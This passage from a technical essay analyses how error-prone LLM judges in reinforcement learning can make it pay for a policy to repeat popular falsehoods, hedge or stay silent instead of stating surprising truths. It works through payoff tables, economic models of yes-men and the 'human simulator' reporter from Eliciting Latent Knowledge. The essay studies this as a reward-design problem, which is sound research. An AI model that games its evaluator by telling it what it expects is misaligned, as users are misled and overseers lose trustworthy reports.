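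Yue and Vance recommend a check of this kind before training, in which the judge scores the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and researchers count the rejections by type of question. The check takes few resources and uses the policy's real answers. However, it misses truths that the policy finds only through search, and it can count a misconception as correct if the policy repeats it consistently. It works best alongside the bands of surprise, since a topic can have a high flag rate even when the judge rates most of the flagged answers as probably true.

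### Why the overall rate hides the fault

Suppose an auditor tests two judges on 1,000 true claims, 950 of them ordinary and 50 surprising.

| Claims | Number | Flagged by judge A | Flagged by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truths | 950 | 19 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| Surprising truths | 50 | 20 (40%) | 1 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 39 (3.9%) | 39 (3.9%) |

Both judges are right about 96.1% of the claims. Judge B's mistakes are spread across all the claims, while more than half of judge A's are on the 5% that are surprising truths. If a developer halved judge A's error rate on ordinary truths, its overall error rate would drop from 3.9% to about 3%, but it would still penalize the policy for two in five of its surprising truths.

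*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers. It also estimates separate rates for groups of answers, since a single rate mixes easy and hard cases. It divides the answers into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, which would be a poor choice here. If judge A's 1,000 claims were split into five equal groups by how surprising they are, the most surprising group would hold the 50 surprising truths and 150 ordinary ones, and its flag rate would be about 11.5%. Smaller groups for the most improbable claims would show the 40% flag rate on surprising truths.

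Narrow bands contain few claims, so the estimates are uncertain. For 20 flags in 50 claims, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 27.6% to 53.8%. For the ordinary truths it runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Fifty claims are plenty to show that judge A treats surprising truths differently, but not to show whether it flags a quarter of them or half. With 200 surprising truths and the same flag rate, the interval narrows to 33.5–46.9%. Reducing the margin to five points either way takes about 370 surprising truths. An auditor would need to draw about 7,400 true claims at random to find that many, so it is better to search for surprising ones deliberately.

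Rewording the same 50 claims adds less than it seems to. At their strictest setting, Yue and Vance's judges tended to reject either all or none of the correct answers to a question, with a correlation of 0.53 between verdicts on the same question. When k verdicts have an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent ones. Five wordings of a claim are then worth 1.6 verdicts, and 250 verdicts on 50 claims are worth about 80. Several claims about one event have the same problem.

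### Errors in both directions

A judge that flags some truths may let through many more falsehoods. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that language models used as verifiers generally tend to accept answers. In one study they cite, such a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in small judges. When the best three made errors, 60–65% of the time they had accepted a wrong answer. The wrongful rejections were concentrated in mathematics and general reasoning, including questions from *TruthfulQA*.

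*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A second scoring model in the same study accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones. The questions were grade-school mathematics, and the wrong answers were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to catch than a policy's real mistakes. Still, a developer who picks a judge only because it rarely accepts errors could end up with one that rejects many correct answers.

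*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked an older model's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Three people marked the same answers, and their majority mark served as the standard. The table counts the answers on which all five models completely contradicted the majority mark.

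| | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Humans gave full marks, all five models gave zero | 9 | 12 |
| Humans gave zero, all five models gave full marks | 13 | 2 |

Giving the models the solution removed most of the undeserved full marks, since they could now detect a wrong final number. They still rejected correct answers, mostly because they failed to recognize them as correct. One question asked how much longer a soccer field is than an American football field. The solution was 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to an answer of 9.361. Models also rejected rough estimates and sound explanations in unexpected words. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the solution as a stricter template, which would explain the three extra cases.

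The humans gave full marks to 652 answers. All five models gave zero to 1.4% of these without the solution and 1.8% with it, so each model's own rate of zeros must be at least as high. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of surprise, because nobody measured what the models believed beforehand and the causes were mostly matters of form. The study does show that five leading models from five companies can all reject the same correct answer, even when given the solution.

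A judge that is lenient overall can still penalize a policy for reporting a surprising truth. If the judge relies on plausibility, it will accept plausible falsehoods and flag implausible truths, and if the falsehoods are more common, it will look lenient in the overall results.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

The audit's result depends on the accuracy of its list of truths. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 claims are actually false. A well-informed judge will find those 10 improbable, so they will all land among the 50 claims classed as surprising truths. The list is then 99% accurate overall but only 80% accurate among the surprising claims. If the judge flags 20 of those 50, including all 10 false ones, its false positive rate will appear to be 40%. But half of those flags are correct, and the real rate is 10 of 40, or 25%.

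Published answer keys contain such errors, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) describes how new benchmarks inherit them by silently copying labels from old ones. Of the items that Land's statistical indicator flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest.

When several strong models contradict the key on a claim, someone has to look up the sources before dropping it, because the key may still be right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a similar criterion to check about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The key was wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%. Deleting them all would lose 653 questions with a correct key and a popular wrong answer, which are promising material for this test.

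Incomplete answer keys have the opposite effect and hide false positives. If a key omits a correct answer, that answer counts as wrong, and a judge that flags it is scored as right. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact matching against a key missed 48 of 115 correct answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in another dataset were factually correct. The falsehoods in a test set need to be checked as carefully as the truths. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked training data that was supposed to contain only wrong answers and found correct ones. Gupta and Joshi put the share at 16.4%.

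The worst audit scores the judge against the same answer key that the judge has in its prompt. GPT-4o often rejected false references in the swapped-reference experiment, but the physics markers mostly followed theirs. When Yeadon and colleagues supplied deliberately false solutions, the average error on the 652 full-mark answers rose from roughly 4–12% of the available marks to 29–60%. An audit that used those false solutions would have counted much of this error as correct marking.

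*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) asks benchmark makers to state whether their labels mean "agrees with the reference" or "factually correct". Measuring false positives on surprising truths requires labels of factual correctness. Feng and colleagues used a good procedure for getting them. They locked the graders' scores before anyone labelled an answer. Two people then looked up the facts independently, seeing only the question and the answer, and a third person settled disagreements.

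### Why averaging judges leaves shared errors

Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts removes random variation but, as Feng and colleagues point out, not the errors the judge makes every time. Averaging across a panel of different judges also doesn't remove errors from a misconception they share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining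 the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

Yue and Vance found a shared doubt of this sort. Their policies had correctly named the capitals of twelve former states in the training questions. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of all answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, much as the single judges did. But the panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong, so a developer could set it less strictly. When set to accept more answers, it rejected two to four of the twelve, while single judges that accepted as many wrong answers rejected four to eight.

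Human reviewers can still use disagreement within a panel to find doubtful verdicts. On the physics questions, the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total marking error. But a misconception shared by every judge produces no disagreement, so a reviewer who reads only the disputed answers will miss the true answers that all the judges penalized because of it.

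## What the penalty makes it profitable to say

The five replies to the Riemann question earn different rewards because the judge accepts some of them more often than others. An accepted answer earns 1, a flagged answer loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. If P is an answer's pass rate, the probability that the judge accepts it, then its average reward is

$$R = P - \lambda(1-P) = (1+\lambda)P - \lambda$$

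This formula has no separate term for truth, so truth affects the reward only if the judge accepts true answers more often than false ones.

For a factual claim, the pass rate depends on how sure the policy is and on two error rates of the judge. Let q be the policy's own probability that the claim is true, f the judge's false positive rate on claims of this kind, and m its miss rate, the share of false claims of this kind that it accepts. Then

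$$P = q(1-f) + (1-q)m$$

Suppose a policy is 95% sure of a surprising claim. The judge flags 40% of surprising truths, like judge A in the audit example, and accepts 5% of similar false claims. The pass rate is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5725. With a penalty of 1, asserting the claim earns 0.145 on average. With a penalty of 2, it earns −0.2825, so the policy would do better to say nothing. If the claim were ordinary, asserting it with the same confidence would earn about 0.80 at a penalty of 2, because judge A flags only 2% of ordinary truths.

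### When silence earns more than the truth

Asserting beats abstaining when R is above zero, which means

$$P > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters and could refuse doubtful ones. Under the rule, refusing is worthwhile when the probability of being correct falls below a threshold set by the penalty for an error. Here the same threshold applies to the probability that the judge approves the answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct.

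With a perfect judge there would be no difference, since f and m would be zero and P would equal q. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recommend penalties with that case in mind. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 50% goes with a penalty of 1, and 90% with a penalty of 9. (The paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

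Suppose a developer follows this advice with a penalty of 2, and tells the policy to answer if it is more than two-thirds confident. A policy that is 95% sure of a surprising truth should then answer, but with the faulty judge in the example it would lose 0.2825 points on average. It would lose points even if it were certain, because the judge would pass the claim only 60% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the policy could gain points by asserting the claim, but it would need to be more than about 82% sure, instead of the 50% needed with an accurate judge.

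For a claim the policy is certain of, P is simply 1 − f. Asserting it then loses to abstaining once the false positive rate exceeds 1/(1+λ). The limit is lower if the policy can hedge and collect partial credit. If a hedge earns h on average, asserting beats it only when

$$f < \frac{1-h}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty λ | Pass rate needed to beat abstaining | Highest f at which asserting a certain truth beats abstaining | The same limit against a hedge that earns 0.3 | Against a hedge that earns 0.5 |
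|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 7% | 5% |

A penalty of 9 seems prudent for something like medical advice, where a confident error can do serious harm. With that penalty, silence scores better on average than answering once the judge flags more than one in ten of the true answers the policy is certain of. If a hedge earns half a point, hedging scores better than answering once the judge flags more than one in twenty. These values of h are illustrative, and how real judges score hedges has to be measured.

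### Why conforming earns more than hedging

So far the policy has chosen between asserting the truth, weakening it and saying nothing. It can also state the popular falsehood. If the judge shares the misconception, it will usually accept that answer. The table assumes that it accepts 90% of such answers and a hedge reliably earns 0.3.

| Reply | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
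| Assert the surprising truth (P = 0.5725) | 0.145 | −0.2825 | −1.1375 | −3.275 |
| Hedge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conform (P = 0.90) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Conforming has the highest expected reward at the first three penalties, even if the policy is certain of the truth. In the Riemann example, the policy can read the certificate and still get a higher expected reward for denying that a proof exists.

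If a developer notices false answers and raises the penalty λ, the falsehood's advantage over the truth grows. The difference between their rewards is (1+λ) times the difference between their pass rates, so it rises from 0.655 at λ = 1 to 3.275 at λ = 9. No value of λ can make the truth earn more than a falsehood that passes more often.

A higher penalty can, however, make hedging more profitable than either the truth or the popular falsehood. Repeating the falsehood also earns less as the penalty rises, because the judge still flags it one time in ten. In this example, hedging earns more than repeating the falsehood once the penalty exceeds 6. In general, hedging is the most profitable reply only if the judge flags both the truth and the falsehood more often than (1−h)/(1+λ), which is 23.3% of the time at a penalty of 2 with h = 0.3. A judge with a firm misconception will rarely flag the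 falsehood that often, because it rates the falsehood as correct. A judge that treats every definite answer on the topic as suspect will flag both often enough.

So if a model learns to hedge under a misinformed judge, something else must explain it. The judge may catch the falsehood fairly often, perhaps because it has partly learned a correction. Or the policy may hardly ever produce the falsehood, as expected of a model that has just read a proof certificate, and training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never samples. Earlier honesty training could also make the policy less likely to lie outright but no less likely to be vague. At a penalty of 2, that effect would have to outweigh the 0.4 points that conforming earns over hedging.

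The same calculation applies to the fifth reply, which asserts the truth and links to evidence. If the evidence raised the pass rate from 57% to 80%, the reply would earn 0.4 at a penalty of 2, more than the hedge earns. To earn more than conforming, the reply would need a pass rate above 90% with this judge.

### Pay for agreeing with the boss

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studied this problem in firms that have no objective measure of a worker's output and rely on a supervisor's opinion. The firm introduces the evaluation to make the worker put in effort, but the evaluation also rewards the worker for conforming to the supervisor's opinion.

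*Why Yes Men*, from Overcoming Bias, describes the model. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. The worker can investigate and get a fairly good estimate, while the boss has a rougher one. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can only check the worker's effort by comparing the two estimates, and pays more when they are close.

This works as long as the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. Say the worker's investigation gives 100, with a typical error of 10, and the boss's estimate has a typical error of 20. The worker's best guess of the boss's figure is then also 100, so the worker can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Now suppose the worker hears a rumour that the boss's figure is 140, or sees the figure itself. The table shows what the worker should believe and what they should say if pay falls with the square of the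 distance between the two reports.

| What the worker learns about the boss's figure | Worker's best estimate of the true number | Best-paid report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| An unreliable rumour that it is 140 (typical error about 22) | 104 | 120 |
| That it is 140 | 108 | 140 |

The boss's estimate contains some information, so a worker who learns of it should move a fifth of the way towards it, from 100 to 108. But the pay scheme rewards reporting the boss's estimate of 140. A worker who does this discards their own estimate, which was the better of the two, and the boss, seeing perfect agreement, will probably conclude that the worker did an excellent job.

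Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, study workers who compete for promotion and find that they become yes men when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little further information arrives. An honesty judge is in the supervisor's position when it grades a surprising truth without search or a reference answer. By definition, a surprising truth contradicts what the judge already strongly believes, and the judge receives no later information that could correct it.

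Overcoming Bias objects that the model leaves out how bosses encourage real yes men to find out what the boss thinks. A boss who only wanted honest effort would keep quiet until the last moment. The post suggests that bosses may want to display dominance, or may have superiors who judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. Neither motive applies to a judge in a training loop. The advice to keep quiet does apply, but a developer would find it hard to follow, because the judge gives verdicts on thousands of answers and each one reveals something about its opinions. The policy may also have learned from much the same text as the judge, in which case it can predict those opinions fairly well before training starts.

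Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagree. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* shows that a suitable contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, the conflict between effort and honesty comes from how the firm pays, and not simply from its reliance on opinion. That is encouraging for reward designers, but a result about rational workers who understand their contracts does not guarantee that a training algorithm would find the honest strategy.

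### Experts with a reputation to protect

Even an evaluator who eventually learns the truth can discourage honest reports. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants to look well informed. The expert receives private information of uncertain quality and makes a report. The evaluator later sees what happened and revises their opinion of the expert's ability.

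In their simplest case there are two possible outcomes. Suppose everyone thinks that a company has a 90% chance of making a profit next year, and an analyst's research, which is right 80% of the time, points to a loss. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a profit is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

The analyst will probably look better by claiming that the research pointed to a profit. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that truthful reporting stops being an equilibrium once the prior is stronger than the expected accuracy of the expert's information, which is 80% here. Past that point, the analyst predicts a profit whatever the research finds, and a client who understands this learns nothing from the prediction. If everyone had put the chance of a profit at 75%, the same research would have lowered it to 43%, and the analyst would have had good reason to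 predict a loss.

When the report can be any number, the expert shades it towards what everybody already expects, for fear that an extreme figure will suggest poor information. In a case with bell-shaped uncertainty, the expert gains most by adjusting the finding for the prior and presenting the result as the original finding. If the consensus forecast for growth is 2%, an economist's own data suggest 6%, and the two deserve equal weight, the economist's best estimate is 4%. The economist instead claims that the data themselves suggested 4%. A client who takes this at face value averages it with the consensus and arrives at 3%, which discounts the surprise twice.

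The theory also predicts vagueness. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), the expert's information varies continuously in strength, and the expert may use any language to report it. In equilibrium the expert uses at most two distinct messages, which can convey the direction of the information but not its strength. This resembles a hedging model turning "a computer has checked every step" into "there have been recent claims". The clients in the theory know how experts behave and allow for it, but somebody who asks a chatbot about the Riemann hypothesis has no reason to suspect that "recent claims" refers to a finished proof.

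In the model, an expert with perfect information reports it truthfully, because the evaluator will see the outcome and give credit for being right. The policy lacks this protection because an honesty judge never sees the outcome. As the thresholds above show, the judge can lead a policy to withhold a correct answer even when the policy is completely certain of it.

The direction of the distortion depends on how the evaluator gives out rewards. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, find that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest exaggerate their differences from one another, because a forecaster who agrees with the crowd and is right has to share the prize. So grading by an imperfect evaluator doesn't always produce conformity, but a penalty for answers the judge finds improbable does, because agreeing with the judge avoids the penalty.

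People don't follow these incentives perfectly. In the laboratory experiment *Looking into Crystal Balls*, many participants reported truthfully even when another report would have served them better. The evaluators also gave too much weight to whether a report turned out to be accurate, which made lying less profitable than the theory predicted. The participants' truthfulness is some evidence that existing honesty can keep a speaker from following the incentives. It is little evidence of how long a language model would resist, because the participants, unlike a model in training, were not adjusted after every round to make their better-paid reports more likely.

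### News that readers already believe

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) make a related argument about newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality will sensibly think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. Newspapers that want to look reliable therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off, including the readers.

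A small example shows how strong the effect can be. A reader gives a certain claim a 2% chance of being true. The reader also thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be excellent, in which case it is always right, or worthless, in which case it flips a coin. If the newspaper reports that the claim is true, the probability that it is excellent becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.04$$

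If the newspaper reports that the claim is false, the probability that it is excellent rises from 50% to 66%. If it makes the surprising report that the claim is true, that probability falls to 4%, so an excellent newspaper loses reputation for reporting a true claim accurately.

The same could happen inside a single answer. If a reply about prime numbers says that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, a judge may decide that the whole reply is unreliable and become more likely to flag claims it would otherwise have passed. This is an inference from Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, which concerns newspapers, not judges. If it holds, the policy loses more by including a surprising truth than the flag rate for that sentence alone would suggest.

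The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth. In the example, if readers later learn that the claim was true, they think the newspaper that reported it is 67% likely to be excellent and are certain that one that denied it is worthless. For a newspaper that knows the claim is true, honest reporting gives the better expected reputation once the chance of such a discovery exceeds about 48%, but that chance is zero in a training loop where nobody looks up the facts.

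### Reporting what the evaluator would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes conforming as a general strategy. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system can predict what will happen to the diamond in more detail than any person could follow. The developers train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

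They train it on cases in which people can work out the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. What the report calls the direct translator puts the system's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera footage would conclude, and says that. Their answers differ when a thief has put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is there, since anyone watching the footage would think so.

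If the graders never make mistakes in training, both reporters earn the same reward, so the developers can't tell from the reward which one they have. If the graders do make mistakes, the simulator earns more because it reproduces those mistakes too.

The second situation arises when an honesty judge has a misconception. Judge A, with its 950 ordinary truths, 50 surprising ones and penalty of 2, is an example. If a policy knows all 1,000 facts and always tells the truth, it earns 0.94 on each ordinary question and −0.2 on each surprising one, an average of 0.883. If it always gives the answer the judge expects, it still earns 0.94 on each ordinary question, because the expected answer there is true. It also earns 0.7 on each surprising question, assuming the judge accepts the popular falsehood 90% of the time, which brings its average to 0.928.

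The advantage is only 0.045 points per question, and all of it comes from 5% of the questions. On the other 95%, an auditor would find no difference between the two policies' answers.

A language model may learn this kind of simulator quite easily. In the vault example, the reporter has to model how a person would interpret the footage, but a policy whose judge learned from similar text only has to answer as it would have before it searched the web. On the Riemann question, it could find the right answer by searching, then ignore the certificate and give the rewarded answer from memory.

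### How well the policy must predict the judge

The rewards in this section assume that the policy treats surprising truths differently from other claims, which it can do only if something about a question indicates how the judge will react. A policy that couldn't distinguish judge A's 50 surprising truths from the 950 ordinary ones would face an overall flag rate of 3.9%. If it were 95% sure of each claim, asserting would earn about 0.75 at a penalty of 2, far more than silence. It would therefore keep telling the truth, even though it would lose some reward on the surprising claims.

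Usually the policy will have some indication of whether the true answer is surprising, such as the topic. Suppose the policy can't tell the questions in a group apart, and a share s of them have surprising true answers. If judge A flags 40% of the surprising true claims and 2% of the other true claims, it flags 2% + 38% × s of all true claims in the group. At a penalty of 2, abstaining from the whole group scores better than answering only if s exceeds about 74%. At a penalty of 9, the threshold falls to about 9%.

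Under the milder penalty, the policy gains from silence only if it is good at recognizing surprising truths. A crude signal is enough under the harsher one, and the policy would stop answering nine ordinary questions on the topic to avoid being penalized for a single surprising answer. A heavy penalty can therefore stop the policy from stating many truths that the judge would have accepted.

The judge's consistency also matters. A judge with a 40% flag rate might flag each surprising truth 40% of the time, or it might always flag the same 40% of them and never flag the others. Yue and Vance's judges were closer to the second pattern. A policy that learned which claims such a judge always flags could abstain on those, assert the other 60%, and earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with −0.2 for asserting all of them. A consistent judge therefore rewards the policy for learning the judge's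 misconceptions and also gives it a clear signal to learn them from.

Conforming requires a policy to know less about the truth than abstaining does, because it can give the expected answer to every question without knowing which of those answers are false. It does need to predict what the judge expects well, and if it predicts wrong, it will state a falsehood that the judge rejects.

The experiment in which a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English is some evidence that models can learn from the reward alone what an evaluator accepts. But language is about the easiest signal to learn, since it was present in every answer. Whether a policy can learn that a judge is wrong about one theorem, and then apply that to other questions, depends on how reinforcement learning generalizes.

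### A mistaken model of the feedback

The calculations also assume that the policy ends up with the reply that actually earns the most reward. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that chooses the best action according to a faulty model of how its evaluator works. The agent can either agree with the user or give an honest correction. Its model assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, an honest correction wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent an evaluator who likes both replies or neither.

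Let the true approval rates be p_S for agreement and p_H for honesty, and let π be the share of occasions on which the agent agrees. The value of θ that best fits the agent's experience is

$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1 - p_H)$$

The agent then agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and answers honestly if θ* is below 0.5. Suppose the evaluator approves 80% of honest answers and 70% of agreeable ones. An agent with a correct model would choose honesty. An agent that currently always agrees sees 70% approval, concludes that θ is 0.7, and infers that honesty would win approval only 30% of the time. It keeps agreeing, and nothing it experiences contradicts that belief. With these approval rates, any agent that starts out agreeing more than 60% of the time ends up always agreeing, while one that starts below 60% settles on honesty.

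Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting outcome for such an agent if the evaluator approves honest answers more than half the time and agreeable ones less than half the time. If both approval rates are above half, either behavior can persist. If both are below half, the agent switches back and forth because each behavior seems to be failing. They report that experiments with six families of language models reproduced the predicted pattern.

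Suppose the popular falsehood replaces agreement in the model. The judge in the running example accepts the falsehood 90% of the time and the surprising truth 57.25% of the time. Because both rates are above half, an agent that conforms on fewer than about 15% of occasions will, unexpectedly, settle on the truth, even though conforming would earn more. A faulty model of the judge can therefore keep an honest policy in place as well as a dishonest one. The honest policy no longer persists once the judge accepts the surprising truth less than half the time. For a policy that is 95% sure, that happens when the judge flags about 48% of surprising truths.

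The same model implies that improving the judge may not restore honesty. Suppose the policy already conforms, and the developer improves the judge until it accepts 80% of surprising truths and 70% of popular falsehoods. Telling the truth would now earn more reward, but the policy has no incentive to try it. Under the theory, the developer can be sure of restoring honesty only if the judge rejects the popular falsehood more than half the time.

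How far this applies to a real training run is uncertain, because the single scale is an assumption about how the agent thinks. GRPO doesn't need such a model. If a group of sampled answers includes a true one and a conforming one, the algorithm favors whichever the judge scored higher. The trap is more plausible when the policy has almost stopped producing one of the two answers, or when what it learned about the judge on one topic carries over to another.

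Another part of the theory doesn't depend on the single scale. In Xu and colleagues' analysis of deception, an agent that never tries a risky action gets no information about its risk, so it can keep any belief about that risk that it could have held at the start. Similarly, a policy that has stopped making a certain kind of claim gets no more verdicts on such claims, so it could stay silent about them long after the developer has corrected the judge.

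## What current judges reward: confidence, vagueness or agreement

The payoff calculations assumed a fixed reward of 0.3 for a hedge. A developer can fix the reward for abstaining because "I don't know" is easy to detect, and Yue and Vance gave it half a point in their experiments. But a hedged answer still makes a claim that the judge has to score, so its reward depends on how a phrase like "I'm not sure, but" affects that score. Several research groups have measured this effect, with conflicting results.

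### Answers that express doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on EMBER, a set of 2,000 short answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-4 wrote half of the answers and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote the other half, and people marked each one right or wrong. GPT-4o then produced two more versions of every answer, one expressing certainty and one expressing doubt, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was correct. The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

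| Judge | Right answer, plain | Right answer, with doubt | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

The wording should have made no difference, because both versions gave the same facts and the judge had the reference answer. It made almost no difference to people. Three human markers were 87.3% accurate on 100 plain answers, and three others were 87.0% accurate on the versions that expressed doubt. Among the models, only GPT-4-turbo slightly favored answers that expressed doubt.

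The columns for wrong answers matter more for surprising truths, because a surprising truth looks like a wrong answer to a misinformed judge. Four of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers when the wording expressed doubt, so a policy would probably gain nothing by adding "I'm not sure" to a claim the judge disbelieves, and might even lose reward. Judge A passed the surprising truth in the running example about 57% of the time. If doubt lowered that rate by 19 points, as it did for GPT-4o's right answers, the rate would be 38%, and the average reward at a penalty of 2 would fall from −0.28 to −0.85.

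Part of the effect may come from clumsy wording. One answer in EMBER says it can't be definitive and then names both a character and the actor who played him, which a judge could take for a contradiction. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, found that clumsy wording can create the whole effect. They wrote plain and hedged versions of a right and a wrong answer to each of 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot with 80 answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the plain right answers but only 60% of the hedged ones. Some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. With better wording and the full set of 5,120 answers, the judge accepted 99.84% of the plain right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

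The same judge again preferred confidence when it compared two answers. When both were right and differed only in wording, it chose the plain one over the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. But it preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one in only 2 of 1,280 comparisons.

Scoring answers in pairs rather than singly can make training discourage hedging. Suppose a policy gives eight true answers to a question, four plain and four hedged. If the judge scores each answer separately and accepts them all, every advantage is zero and GRPO favors neither wording. If the judge instead compares answers in pairs and prefers the plain ones, and the reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins, the plain answers get positive advantages and the hedged ones negative advantages. Training then discourages hedging even where the policy is uncertain.

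Newer judges resist confident falsehoods well when they know the truth. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 pairs of answers to *TruthfulQA* questions, made the false answers assertive and the true ones tentative, and asked models to pick the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 picked it 99.0% of the time, and two open-weight models 92–93% of the time. Invented citations were more persuasive. When the false answer cited made-up studies and the true one was plain, Claude was right 78.8% of the time and Google's Gemma 4 51.0%. A judge that scores 99% evidently already knows nearly all the correct answers, so the test can't show how it treats a tentative true answer that it believes is false.

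The choice of judge also makes a large difference. In a similar test of 18 judges, Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so. This overturned 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts but 68.4% of those from Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge.

### Scores learned from people's preferences

Many developers train the policy with a reward model, which gives each answer a single number and usually no explanation. To build one, they show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a model to predict those choices. If people dislike answers that express doubt, the reward model learns to give those answers lower scores.

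*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that an early reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices were also biased against hedged answers, but not in favor of emphatic ones. EMBER's human markers had no comparable bias, probably because they checked answers against a reference instead of choosing the one they liked better.

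The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a standard ranking, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, since the hedge warns the reader, but all five models preferred the plain one. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained with such a model would lose reward for hedging a surprising truth, which would give a plainly worded popular falsehood a further advantage.

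### Claims too broad to refute

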